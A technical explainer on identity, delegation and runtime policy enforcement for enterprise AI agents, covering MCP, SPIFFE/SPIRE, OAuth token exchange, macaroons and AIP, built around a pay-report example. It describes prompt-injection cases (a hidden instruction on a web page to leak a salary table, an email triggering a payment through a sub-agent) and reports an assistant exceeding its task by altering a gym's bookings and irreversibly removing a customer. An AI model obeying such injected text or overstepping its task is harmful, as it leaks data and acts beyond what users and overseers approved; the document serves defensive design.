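# Runtime Policy Enforcement and Identity for Enterprise AI Agents

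## How enterprise AI agents act and what can go wrong

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools. Companies give agents access to their files, databases, mailboxes and customer records so that employees can ask for an outcome and leave the steps to the software. Runtime policy enforcement means checking each step against the company's rules when the agent attempts it, and blocking any step that breaks them. These checks depend on identity, because the system can't apply a rule about who may read a file until it establishes which agent is asking and on whose behalf. Engineers developed most of the underlying ideas about fifty years ago for shared mainframes, where people with different access rights ran programs on one machine, and those ideas only partly fit AI agents.

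### From model output to action

A language model by itself produces only text. It can list the steps of a task, but the user has to open the calendar, create the ticket and send the email (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). An agent carries out these steps through a harness, the software around the model that turns its output into actions and returns the results.

The harness sends the model the user's request and a definition of every available tool. Each definition has a name, a plain-language description and a schema for the arguments. The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with particular arguments. The harness runs the function, or passes the call to a server that runs it, and adds the result to the model's next input. This cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer.

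*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats the tool call as the basic unit of security analysis, because that is where a plan turns into an effect outside the model. The model only requests an action, such as opening a spreadsheet or mailbox. Other software carries it out with its own credentials, so a check can inspect the call and refuse it before it runs. However, tool results enter the same stream of text as the user's instructions, and the model can't reliably tell the two apart.

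Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 as an open standard for this exchange. An MCP client inside the harness asks a server which tools it offers, receives the definitions, and later sends calls and receives results. In the version that the Model Context Protocol (2026) project released on 28 July 2026, every request stands alone and carries a description of the client. A call that reads a salary spreadsheet would look roughly like this (some fields omitted):

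```
{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":1,"method":"tools/call",
 "params":{"name":"read_file",
           "arguments":{"path":"hr/salaries.xlsx"},
           "_meta":{"io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
                    {"name":"hr-assistant","version":"1.0"}}}}
```

The name "hr-assistant" is a label that the client fills in for itself. It proves nothing about the sender.

The protocol has spread fast. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the MCP development kits, a fourfold increase within the year, though many of those presumably come from automated software builds. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which act on systems.

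MCP covers discovery, invocation and responses. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), MCP's authorization specification also standardizes authentication to a server and coarse-grained scopes, which define the operations and resources a credential permits. But the protocol has no built-in step that decides whether a particular agent may make a particular call, with the given arguments, at that moment. Microsoft pointed out this gap in April 2026, when it presented a toolkit for filling it. The usual solution is a gateway, an intermediary that receives an agent's tool calls and decides whether to forward them.

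### Identity, permission and the pay report

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines what that requester may do. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) used the terms this way and gave the name "principal" to the entity to which a system grants permissions and attributes actions. An agent can easily be authenticated without being authorized, since it can present a valid token while attempting something the user has not given it authority to do. The paper also set out the principle of least privilege, which holds that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires.

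Suppose an employee asks an agent for a report on how the company's pay compares with the market. The agent reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches benchmarks from the web, summarizes both and emails the result. The employee is allowed to see the spreadsheet, the benchmarks are public, and sending email is part of the agent's job, so policy permits every call. The calls also satisfy least privilege, since the task needs all of them.

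Salary data can still leave the company. If the email goes to an outside consultant, it may list the pay of named employees when averages would have been enough. The agent reads the spreadsheet before it searches for benchmarks, so its search terms could send salaries to an outside server. If a hosted service writes the summary, it receives the whole input.

Zhou and Zhang work through a similar report-writing task and conclude that each boundary the data crosses needs its own authorization decision. Permission to read a document does not include permission to send it on. Saltzer and Schroeder described this problem in 1975 under the heading "putting strings on information". They gave the example of a tax adviser who may see a client's income but should not be able to pass it to a firm that prepares mailing lists. They wrote that few computer systems at the time could enforce such a restriction,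 and that the mechanisms were incomplete.

### Five sources of harm

The leak in the pay report can begin in at least five ways, and the remedies differ.

Prompt injection happens when an agent reads data containing text that the model follows as an instruction. A benchmark page might include a line, invisible to human visitors, that tells the agent to append the full salary table and copy the email to another address. The attacker doesn't need an account at the company, only a page that the agent will fetch. Telling the model to ignore such text offers limited protection. Microsoft ran 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial, against an agent protected only by safety instructions in its prompt, and reported a policy violation rate of 26.67%, or more than one adversarial attempt in four. The test was small and internal, and Microsoft was promoting a toolkit, so the exact figure deserves little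 weight. Still, a safeguard that fails anywhere near that often isn't a security boundary. Tracking where data comes from is a more direct remedy. If the system records that text derives from the salary file, or that an address came from a web page, it can refuse to send the email whether or not the model followed the injected line.

An agent can also make mistakes without any attacker involved. For example, the model may pick the wrong person from the address book, or paste individual rows when the employee wanted totals. Rules on a tool call's arguments, such as allowing only recipients inside the company, catch some of these mistakes, and human approval before irreversible steps catches some of the others.

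An agent that exceeds its task is a different case, because it may achieve exactly what the user asked for in a way that nobody approved. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, highlighted an incident reported by ABC News. An AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. Privileges that cover a single task and then expire reduce the risk of such actions. Rules that forbid a step based on the agent's earlier actions can also reduce it.

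Sometimes the user is the attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five foreign counterparts, describes a hypothetical agent that has broad write access so that it can install software patches. An insider asks it to patch all machines and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the insider is not in the privileged IT group and could not have deleted the logs himself. The countermeasure is delegation, in which one principal authorizes another to act for it and both are recorded. The system can then limit the agent to what its user could have done. In the pay report example, delegation would stop an employee with no access to salaries from getting them through an agent that has access.

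Finally, someone may steal the agent's credential and use it without the agent. A copied token that opens the salary spreadsheet works from any program, and the log records the access under the trusted agent's name. The same guidance attributes such thefts to keys that organizations leave unchanged for long periods, share among several agents or protect poorly. Workload identity, a cryptographically provable identity for running software, lets each agent have its own keys, and tokens that expire in minutes give a thief less time to use them. Neither measure does much to stop prompt injection, in which the real agent makes the harmful call with a valid token.

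### The confused deputy

The patching agent is an example of the confused deputy problem, named in Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. The paper tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Operators there gave a compiler a license to write files in a system directory so that it could record statistics on its own use. The directory also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The operating system let the compiler open that file because the compiler had the license, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

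Hardy argues that the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, its own license and the user who invoked it, and could not specify which to use for a given write. Checking file names did not help, since a legitimate user might want output in that same directory. Tymshare added a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify an object and authorize its use. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the output file. A user who had no capability for the billing records could not give the compiler one.

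An agent takes direction from more parties than Hardy's compiler did. It acts for the user, under the company's configuration, on text from strangers. Surapani and colleagues therefore classify prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy problem, in which untrusted content causes the agent to misuse the user's authority. In the pay report example, capabilities would help only partly. If the employee gives the agent references to only one spreadsheet and one recipient, injected text cannot redirect the email. It can still change what the email contains, because the agent legitimately holds both references and neither restricts which data may pass from the spreadsheet to the recipient.

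### The reference monitor

Deciding whose authority applies is useless unless something enforces the decision. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) addressed this problem for the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer. Earlier defenses had concentrated on keeping outsiders out, but Anderson's panel assumed a malicious user who already had legitimate access and could run his own programs.

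The panel's answer was the reference monitor, which checks every reference that a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do. One can picture the list as a matrix with a row for each subject (a user or program), a column for each object, and entries such as READ or WRITE. Anderson attached three requirements to the mechanism:

1. It must be tamper-proof, since a user who can alter the check can remove it.
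2. The system must always invoke it. Any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus, and has to meet the same standards.
3. It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that the first two requirements hold.

The report applied them to GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, running on a Honeywell machine. The hardware confined each user program to its own memory, but the operating system mostly ran with that confinement switched off, even when working on a user's behalf, so the check did not always take place. Even if the operating system itself counted as the monitor, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

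The same requirements are useful for evaluating proposals for controlling agents. A rule written only in the prompt is not tamper-proof, because injected text can lead the model to ignore it. A gateway that handles every MCP call fails the second requirement if the agent can also reach the network through a command line. A second language model that checks the first one's calls may be useful, but no one can test it completely.

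Even a monitor that met all three requirements would allow the pay report. The agent's row in the matrix holds READ for the spreadsheet, READ for the web and SEND for email, and each call matches its entry. The matrix cannot record that the content of one call came from another.

### Permissions fixed in advance

An administrator who grants rights to a conventional payroll program can, at least in principle, read the code to see which files it opens and grant access to those. An agent's code doesn't show what the agent will access. Zhou and Zhang explain that code fixes which component calls which in conventional distributed systems, while an agent works out its control flow at run time from text that mixes instructions with outside observations. Even identical prompts can lead to different actions. No one can review every possible sequence of actions individually, since 20 tools allow 20⁴,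 or 160,000, sequences of four calls, before counting the different arguments each call can take.

This makes it hard for the administrator to decide how much access to grant. Narrow, safe permissions may block the agent when it discovers partway through the task that the benchmarks are in a different database, while permissions that cover every plausible way to do the task also allow many that nobody wants. Zhou and Zhang add two further difficulties. First, information the agent finds along the way may properly influence what it does without authorizing any action. For example, the agent can get the consultant's address from a company directory, but finding it there doesn't authorize the agent to send the consultant salary data. Second, conditions change during the task, so the approval for a queued email may no longer be valid when the email is sent.

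A check at the start of a session does not handle any of these problems well. The joint guidance gives the example of a customer support agent that keeps relying on cached authorization decisions after an attacker has compromised one of its components. The agent then reaches account functions that should have required a fresh check on every request.

### What the national cyber agencies ask for

The Australian Signals Directorate published that guidance on 1 May 2026 with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Its broadest and most restrictive recommendation is that organizations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never grant them broad or unrestricted access. On a plain reading, this rules out the pay report, because salaries are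 sensitive whatever the controls around them.

For the agents that remain, the agencies want developers to build each one as a distinct principal with its own keys or certificates. They want operators to keep a registry of agents and deny access to any agent not listed. Each agent should have only the privileges its task requires. For high-impact actions, the system should issue just-in-time credentials, which are created only when needed. The agent should also present fresh cryptographic proof of its identity before every privileged call. A central policy decision point, which evaluates the rules, should verify identity and authorization for each request.

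The guidance also calls for human approval before high-impact actions such as system resets, outbound network transfers and the deletion of critical records. Designers and operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Organizations should log tool use in human-readable form and keep agents in enclaves where they cannot write to the logs. They should also hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, which would have stopped the insider with the patching agent.

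The guidance covers sequences of calls in less detail. The agencies warn that agents may chain tools in unanticipated ways, and they call for anomaly detection and for data loss prevention tuned to agents, but they do not specify how a decision on one request should take account of earlier ones. They also provide no measurements of how well any of the controls work, and they concede that methods for evaluating agent security are still immature. Until those methods improve, the agencies advise assuming that agents may behave unexpectedly and putting reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

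## Giving an agent an identity it can prove

The national cyber agencies want every agent to be a distinct principal with its own keys, but most companies probably fall short of that. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites an estimate that only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as separate principals. Another 45.6% run them on shared API keys, the secret strings a program sends with each request, and the rest let agents use people's credentials. The figures are second-hand, but they fit the complaints standards bodies have made this year.

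### What a shared key hides

Suppose the pay-report agent, a recruiting agent and a nightly payroll script all reach the company's file store through one service account (an account for software rather than a person) called `svc-hr`. Salary data leaks, and the file store's log shows that `svc-hr` opened the salary spreadsheet at 14:02. Investigators can't tell which of the three programs made the request, or for which employee. A thief with a copy of the account's key would have produced the same log entry. Changing the key would lock out the thief, but it would also stop all three programs until someone updated each of them, which is one reason such keys stay in use so long.

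According to *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), static API keys don't prove identity, because any person or program that obtains one can use it. People also leave them in configuration files and logs. If an agent uses an employee's account instead, the log records the employee's name, and nobody can tell afterwards which of them opened a file.

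### How SPIFFE and SPIRE issue an identity

Workload identity removes the need for a shared secret. A widely used standard for it is SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, which engineers developed for ordinary cloud services before companies had agents to identify. SPIRE, the SPIFFE Runtime Environment, is software that implements it. A SPIFFE identifier for the pay-report agent might be:

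```
spiffe://example.com/agent/hr-assistant
```

The part after the double slash is the trust domain, and one authority vouches for all names within it. The company chooses the rest of the name. Other software has to check the agent before it gets this name, whereas the agent can use the "hr-assistant" label in its MCP calls without that check.

An administrator first registers the agent by creating an entry on the SPIRE server that ties the identifier to a set of conditions. For example, the entry might require the process to run from a particular container image (a packaged copy of a program and its files), on the HR department's cluster of machines, and under a particular account on that cluster.

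The next step, attestation, happens when the agent starts. The agent has no password to present, so it asks a SPIRE component on the same machine for an identity. That component collects facts about the process from the operating system and the platform, which the process can't easily falsify, and SPIRE compares them with the registration entry. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), describes the same pattern in general terms and adds that riskier deployments may require several independent signals, such as evidence from security hardware or records of where the software came from.

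If the facts match, SPIRE issues a SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document, or SVID. The common form is an X.509 certificate, the format that websites use for encrypted connections. Its main contents would be:

```
Name:         spiffe://example.com/agent/hr-assistant
Public key:   (matches a private key that the harness holds)
Valid from:   09:00
Valid until:  10:00
Serial no.:   (unique to this certificate)
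Signature:    (by the certificate authority for example.com)
```

The certificate contains no permissions. It also omits the employee, the task, the model and the prompt.

To present the certificate, the harness opens a mutual TLS connection to the file store, in which each side shows its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. A stolen certificate is useless without that key. (SPIFFE also defines a token form, the JWT-SVID, which anyone who copies it can use until it expires.)

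Mutual TLS alone doesn't identify the agent to the file store when a gateway sits between them. The agent's connection ends at the gateway, which opens a new one, so the file store sees the gateway's certificate. Kasselman and colleagues therefore also describe proofs that travel with the request. In one, the agent uses its private key to sign a short token containing the intended recipient, an expiry time and a unique number. The file store can verify the signature even if the request passes through gateways, and it can reject a resent copy if it checks those fields.

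In the last step, rotation, SPIRE replaces the certificate and its key before they expire. Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) describes a demonstration in which certificates last one hour and renew automatically. The issuer can also repeat its checks at each renewal.

Kasselman and colleagues require that the language model never have access to the agent's credentials, so that injected text can't cause it to reveal them. The harness holds the private key and uses it when the model requests a call.

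With these pieces in place, the file store can record `hr-assistant` in its log, and the company can cut off that agent without stopping the payroll script. The log still doesn't include the name of the employee who asked for the report. Kasselman and colleagues want audit records to identify that person too, along with the resource, action, decision and time, but the person's name has to come from delegation.

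### What the name refers to

"The pay-report agent" could mean a type of agent, one running copy of it, or a particular combination of model, prompt and tools. A single identifier rarely covers all of these.

| What the identity names | Possible evidence | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent type | The path `/agent/hr-assistant` | When the company defines a new role |
| Running instance | A certificate's key and serial number | At every restart or renewal |
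| Model, prompt and tools | Model version, hash of the prompt, list of tools | At every update |

A SPIFFE path usually names an agent's type. Red Hat's demonstration deploys one generic summarizer several times under names such as `summarizer-hr` and `summarizer-tech`, so the names distinguish roles even though the software is identical. Most of the certificates in that demonstration belong to the long-running services that handle requests, while a separate signed token carries the agent's name. A document service that checked only the certificate could identify the calling service but not the agent.

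Commercial platforms have the same difficulty on a larger scale, since they may host many agents for each customer. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft by an Anthropic engineer, proposes that the platform give each agent an opaque identifier and vouch for it with a signature. The platform may never reassign an identifier, because a new agent could then inherit permissions that an administrator forgot to remove from a deleted one.

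Running instances are harder to tell apart. Otsuka and colleagues point out that one configuration may run as thousands of copies at once. Copies that match the same SPIRE entry share an identifier and differ only in their keys and certificates, so an investigator can find a particular run only if the logs include the certificate's serial number or a request number. Sub-agents can make the record even less clear. At an IETF meeting in July 2026, Karthik Rampalli described sub-agents that use the credentials of the agent that started them. Every request then appears to come from the parent, and the agents are in effect sharing a service account, which the identity system was supposed to prevent.

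The difference between type and configuration matters most during updates. If the company switches `hr-assistant` to a new model or rewrites its prompt, but nobody changes the SPIRE entry, the agent receives the same identifier and keeps all its permissions. It may behave differently, though, for example by pasting rows from the spreadsheet instead of calculating averages as the old version did. Any testing that justified those permissions was done on the old configuration, and the log doesn't show that the configuration changed.

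It is better to keep the agent's identifier and check the configuration behind it than to change the identifier at every update, which would also mean editing every policy that mentions the agent. Kasselman and colleagues require identifiers to stay stable. Their draft lets the issuer consider software measurements and configuration when it decides whether to grant a credential, so a company could record a hash of the approved prompt and tool list and refuse to renew the certificate if the current hash differs. With one-hour certificates, an unapproved prompt could still run for up to an hour.

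This works only for things the company can measure. Changing a prompt stored in the container image changes the image's hash, but changing a prompt that the agent loads from a database after starting does not. If an outside provider hosts the model, the company sees a version name and has to trust that the model behind it hasn't changed. Otsuka and colleagues note that model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's training and testing, offer no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model matches the description.

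### What attestation leaves open

Suppose the company has done all of this properly, and the agent runs from the approved image with the approved model and prompt. The agent then fetches the benchmark page, and the model follows the hidden instruction in it. The mail server still finds a valid certificate, because the real agent is sending the message. Keeping the key away from the model doesn't prevent this, since the harness uses the key for whatever calls the model requests.

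Attestation proves which software is running, but not that the model's current instructions come from a legitimate source. Otsuka and colleagues write that workload identity "authenticates the container and not the content". More frequent attestation wouldn't help much, because injected text is in the model's working input, which changes with every tool result, so there is no approved version to compare it with. At the next renewal, the container image and prompt would be unchanged, and the agent would receive a new certificate.

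### Registries of agents

A SPIRE entry records the conditions for issuing a name, but not who is responsible for the agent or whether the company still needs it. An agent registry records that information. Microsoft offers one called Entra Agent ID, and Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services have their own agent identity services. For the pay-report agent, a useful entry would include the SPIFFE identifier, the team that owns the agent, its purpose, the approved model and prompt, and a date by which the owner must renew or retire it. Someone also has to take over the entry when the owner leaves the company.

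Retiring an agent is easy to get wrong because it may have accounts in several systems. An agent that the registry lists as retired may still have a working account on the file store. The NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) suggests SCIM, the System for Cross-domain Identity Management, as a possible way to handle this. SCIM automates the creation, updating and removal of identities across systems.

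A registry also has to find the agents. Red Hat's demonstration uses Kagenti, an open-source project that finds the machine-readable descriptions published by compatible agents and creates an entry from each one. A newly deployed agent, such as one called `summarizer-everything`, gets listed but can't open anything until an administrator writes a policy for it. Automatic discovery keeps the inventory current for agents that run on the company's platform and publish a description. It misses agents that employees install on their laptops, and NIST acknowledges that local deployments make a central inventory hard to keep.

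Otsuka and colleagues add that commercial governance products, such as those from Saviynt and RadiantOne, assume that each agent already has a trustworthy identity. If the pay-report agent has a complete registry entry but logs in as `svc-hr`, the company knows who owns the agent but can't tell which actions the agent took.

### The IETF draft and the NIST project

The draft by Kasselman and colleagues, who include employees of Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta, is the most developed attempt to turn these practices into a common profile. It treats an agent as a workload and arranges existing standards into layers, from identifiers and credentials up to authorization, monitoring and compliance, without defining new protocols. It calls static API keys an "antipattern" for agent identity.

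Kasselman and colleagues first submitted the draft on 2 March 2026. Three months later, the minutes of the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), a meeting of the working group on workload identity, recorded broad interest and some doubts. Yaron Sheffer compared the draft to a shopping list of standards and wanted it to explain when workload identity alone is enough and when an agent also needs OAuth, the common standard for granting limited access. At the IETF meeting in July, most of those who spoke supported the work, but one participant objected that it conflated definitions, and another doubted that every agent is a workload. This last doubt seems justified for an agent on a laptop that holds only an account name and a secret, since there may be no platform to attest anything about it. Kasselman and colleagues had suggested in June that device-management software could supply the evidence in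 such cases.

The working group has since adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, and by 9 September 2026 had replaced it with its own version, `draft-ietf-wimse-aims`. This version is now the group's working document, and its text can still change.

In February, Kasselman, Lombardo and Rosomakho (2026) gave attestation its own section in their draft and described it as identity proofing for agents. The July revision treats it as part of issuing credentials, under the broader name "posture assessment", and requires no particular method. The permitted evidence ranges from hardware measurements to an operator's assertion. Two companies could therefore follow the draft while checking very different things, so a business that receives requests from another company's agent would need to ask what evidence the certificate was based on.

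NIST is at an earlier stage. The paper by Booth and colleagues proposes a project at its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) to build and document a working example with commercial products. The project would cover agents inside enterprises and exclude those from untrusted outside sources. Much of the paper is questions, including whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task, and whether it should be tied to particular hardware. The proposed scope also includes tracking where prompts and input data come from, which attestation cannot do.

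The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announces his talk, scheduled for 10 November 2026, on what NIST learned from them. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the comments and invites more on a rolling basis. The page now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the paper used "AI". The practice guide, which would show companies how to put the standards together, is still only planned.

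## Acting for a user: delegation and chains of agents

A workload certificate identifies `hr-assistant` but not the employee who asked for the report. The simplest way to include the employee's identity is to give the agent her access token, the credential she received when she signed in. The file store then applies her permissions, so the agent can't open anything she couldn't, but the store can't distinguish the agent from the employee. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) calls this impersonation. In delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token names both the user and the agent that represents her.

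A company can limit an impersonation token to certain operations or a short period. But the file store can't distinguish the agent from the employee, so it can't apply stricter rules to the agent.

### Exchanging two tokens for one

Token exchange (IETF RFC 8693) is the standard way to obtain a delegation token. It relies on an authorization server, the service that issues access tokens and is often part of a company's sign-in system.

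Suppose the employee is called Dana, and she asks for the pay report at 14:02. The harness holds a subject token, which identifies Dana and comes from her sign-in, and an actor token, which identifies the agent and comes from its workload identity. It sends both to the authorization server (some fields omitted):

```
grant_type    = urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
subject_token = (identifies dana@example.com)
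actor_token   = (identifies spiffe://example.com/agent/hr-assistant)
resource      = https://files.example.com
scope         = files:read
```

The server must validate both tokens, which for signed tokens usually means checking the signature, issuer and expiry time. It then decides whether this agent may act for this person, based on either company policy or a `may_act` field in Dana's token that names the agents allowed to act for her. The server should also authenticate the program that sends the request. Jones and colleagues leave this to each deployment, but warn that without authentication, anyone with a stolen token could exchange it for other tokens.

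If the request passes, the server issues a new token. Decoded, it might look like this:

```
{
  "iss":   "https://login.example.com",
  "aud":   "https://files.example.com",
  "sub":   "dana@example.com",
  "act":   { "sub": "spiffe://example.com/agent/hr-assistant" },
  "scope": "files:read",
  "nbf":   1791381720,
  "exp":   1791382020
}
```

This is a JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed set of fields called claims. The audience, `aud`, is the file store, so the mail server should reject the token. The subject, `sub`, is Dana, and `act` identifies the agent acting for her. The last two claims are times in seconds, five minutes apart.

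If the harness had left out the actor token, the server could have issued only an impersonation token. Even with both tokens, the server's configuration determines whether the new token names both parties, so a company that wants both names in its logs has to configure the server to include them.

The agent also needs to send email. A single token request for both the file store and the mail server would apply every listed scope to both services. If the scopes are simply `read` and `send`, the token would also let the agent read Dana's mail. A separate token exchange for each service avoids this.

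An exchange doesn't link the old tokens to the new one. If the company ends Dana's session at 14:03, the agent's token keeps working until 14:07 unless the company's own software passes the revocation on.

### Three sets of permissions

With both names in the token, the file store can look up what Dana may do and what the agent may do. The scope adds a third limit, the task grant, which covers what the agent may do for this particular request. The agent's effective authority should be the intersection of the three:

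E = U ∩ A ∩ T

Here U is the user's permissions, A is the agent's permissions, and T is the task grant. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) sets out a similar requirement for agents in general. Its system checks every action against the agent's identity and delegated authority, and the company's existing access policy must also allow the action.

For the pay report, the sets might be:

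```
U = {read salaries, read bank details, edit salaries, send email}
A = {read salaries, read bank details, read job offers, send email}
T = {read salaries, edit salaries, read job offers, send email}

U ∩ A ∩ T = {read salaries, send email}
```

The task grant here is too broad. Whoever wrote it let the agent read the company's offers to job candidates, as a source of market data, and edit the spreadsheet, on the assumption that it would add a column. The other two sets remove both permissions.

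Leaving out any one of the sets adds a permission. Without U, the agent can read the job offers, which Dana isn't allowed to see. She could then get them by asking the agent, making the agent a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler. Without A, the agent can use Dana's authority to edit salaries, although the company never approved the agent to change pay. Without T, the agent can read employees' bank details. Dana and the agent are both allowed to do that, but the report doesn't require it, and an instruction hidden in a benchmark page could exploit the permission.

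The rule also blocks some reasonable requests. An employee who can't see individual salaries might still be entitled to a department average, but the agent can't read the salaries on her behalf to calculate it. The company would have to offer the average as a separate operation and give her permission to use it.

Even the correct intersection doesn't prevent the salary leak, because it permits both reading salaries and sending email. The `files:read` scope in Dana's token is also far coarser than the task grant above. Surapani and colleagues point out that such a scope doesn't specify which documents the task concerns or who may receive the results.

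### A second hop

Now suppose `hr-assistant` hands part of the work to a sub-agent called `summarizer`, which reads the spreadsheet itself. `hr-assistant` sends it a token with `summarizer` as the audience. The sub-agent presents this token, along with one that identifies itself, and receives a new token for the file store. The `act` claim is now nested:

```
"sub": "dana@example.com",
"act": {
  "sub": "spiffe://example.com/agent/summarizer",
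  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://example.com/agent/hr-assistant" }
}
```

The outer `act` identifies the current actor, and the inner one identifies the agent before it. An investigator can follow the chain from the file store back to Dana. But the chain doesn't limit what `summarizer` can do, because the standard requires the file store to base access decisions only on the token's top-level claims and the current actor. If `summarizer` may read bank details and `hr-assistant` may not, the inner `act` won't stop `summarizer` from reading them for Dana.

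The narrowing therefore has to happen during the exchange. The authorization server should start with the authority that `hr-assistant` had and intersect it with the sub-agent's own permissions and the grant for its part of the task:

E₂ = E₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ T₂

Jones and colleagues allow the new token to have a narrower scope but don't require it. If a server just copies Dana's name into the new token and looks up the permissions of `summarizer`, it drops the first agent's limits.

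Surapani and colleagues describe how delegation can go wrong. A user asks an agent to summarize invoices from an inbox, and one of the messages contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent, but not the restriction that the task is read-only. The sub-agent presents a valid credential to the payment service, which can't detect that the instruction came from an email and makes the payment. Surapani and colleagues use the term "authority drift" for cases like this, in which the permissions used at the end of a chain exceed those granted at the start, or become harder to trace.

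### Letting the holder narrow the token

With token exchange, every hop requires a request to the authorization server. The server can then apply current policy and record each delegation, but delegation stops when the server is unavailable. Some other designs let whoever holds a token restrict its permissions without contacting a server.

Macaroons, which Arnar Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, do this with a chain of keyed hashes. A keyed hash (HMAC) combines a key and a text into a short value that nobody can compute without the key or run backwards. The file store, which has a secret key K, could issue a macaroon that only permits reading. `hr-assistant` could then restrict it to one file before giving it to `summarizer`:

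```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "macaroon 4817")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "operation = read")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "file = hr/salaries.xlsx")
```

`summarizer` receives the three texts and s2. It can add another restriction by hashing again, but removing the last one would require s1, which it can't work out from s2. The file store repeats the calculation from K, compares the result and checks that the request meets every restriction.

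The weakness of macaroons, according to *AIP* (Prakash, 2026), is that every service that verifies them needs the secret key and could therefore forge them. This matters little if the file store verifies only macaroons it issued. It matters more if the file store, mail server and payroll system share a key, because an attacker who takes over one of them can create credentials for all three.

Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) replaces the shared secret with public-key signatures, which a service can check but not produce. The person or system that starts a task signs the first block of a token, which lists the permitted tools, a spending limit, an expiry time and the maximum number of delegations. Each agent that delegates appends another signed block naming the next agent and stating the purpose. In one example, an orchestrating agent may use any tool and spend $5.00. It grants a research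 agent search and browsing with a limit of $0.50, and the research agent grants a temporary sub-agent only search with a limit of $0.10. A service checking the token rejects it if any block grants more than the one before.

Each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes to the token, and checking a token with five delegations took less than a millisecond. In a test with two agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, the protocol accounted for 2.35 of 2,749 milliseconds, or 0.086%. Prakash ran that test only ten times and did everything on a single machine. A service that has to fetch another company's public key over the internet would take longer. He also didn't compare AIP with an OAuth authorization server, so the results don't show how much time AIP saves over one.

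Prakash also reports that AIP blocked all 600 attempted attacks, which fell into six categories. Ordinary signed JWTs blocked four of the categories, but not exceeding the delegation limit or leaving the purpose blank. Ordinary JWTs have no rules about either, so AIP's success in those two categories mostly confirms that the software enforces AIP's own rules. None of the attacks involved an agent misusing permissions it legitimately held, a threat Prakash treats as outside the protocol's scope.

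AIP depends on services checking the tokens properly and on companies protecting their keys and domain names. Its first version relies on tokens that last less than an hour and provides few ways to revoke them earlier. Spending limits apply to each token separately, so an agent with a one-dollar limit could give five sub-agents a dollar each, and all five tokens would pass.

Macaroons and AIP both prevent a sub-agent from widening its token, but neither makes the first agent narrow the token enough before passing it on. If `hr-assistant` passes on all its permissions, the token is still valid. An authorization server can refuse to issue a token that is too broad for the subtask, which is a good reason to accept the extra request inside one company.

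### What MCP requires

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) specification makes authorization optional. Servers that support it over HTTP should follow rules based on OAuth 2.1, while servers that run as local processes take credentials from their environment. WorkOS (2026), which sells identity software, described the 28 July revision as still current in September.

When an agent first calls a protected server without a token, the server returns an error with the location of its authorization details and often the required scopes. Usually, the MCP client then opens a browser, the user approves the request, and the client receives a token. The client must specify which server the token is for, and the server must reject tokens meant for any other server. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) page also forbids a server from forwarding the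 agent's token to another service. An MCP server in front of the file store would need a separate token to access it, which it could obtain through token exchange.

If the agent later needs more access, the server can return an error listing the missing scopes. The client then requests a token with those scopes and all those it requested before, to keep permissions it still needs. An agent that starts with `files:read` and briefly needs `files:write` therefore gets a token with both, and its access can grow over a long session.

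The core specification doesn't build on the token exchange standard, so a server can comply without ever receiving an `act` claim. Many servers may not comply even with the core specification. Prakash cites a 2025 scan by the security company Knostic in which all of the roughly 2,000 MCP servers lacked authentication.

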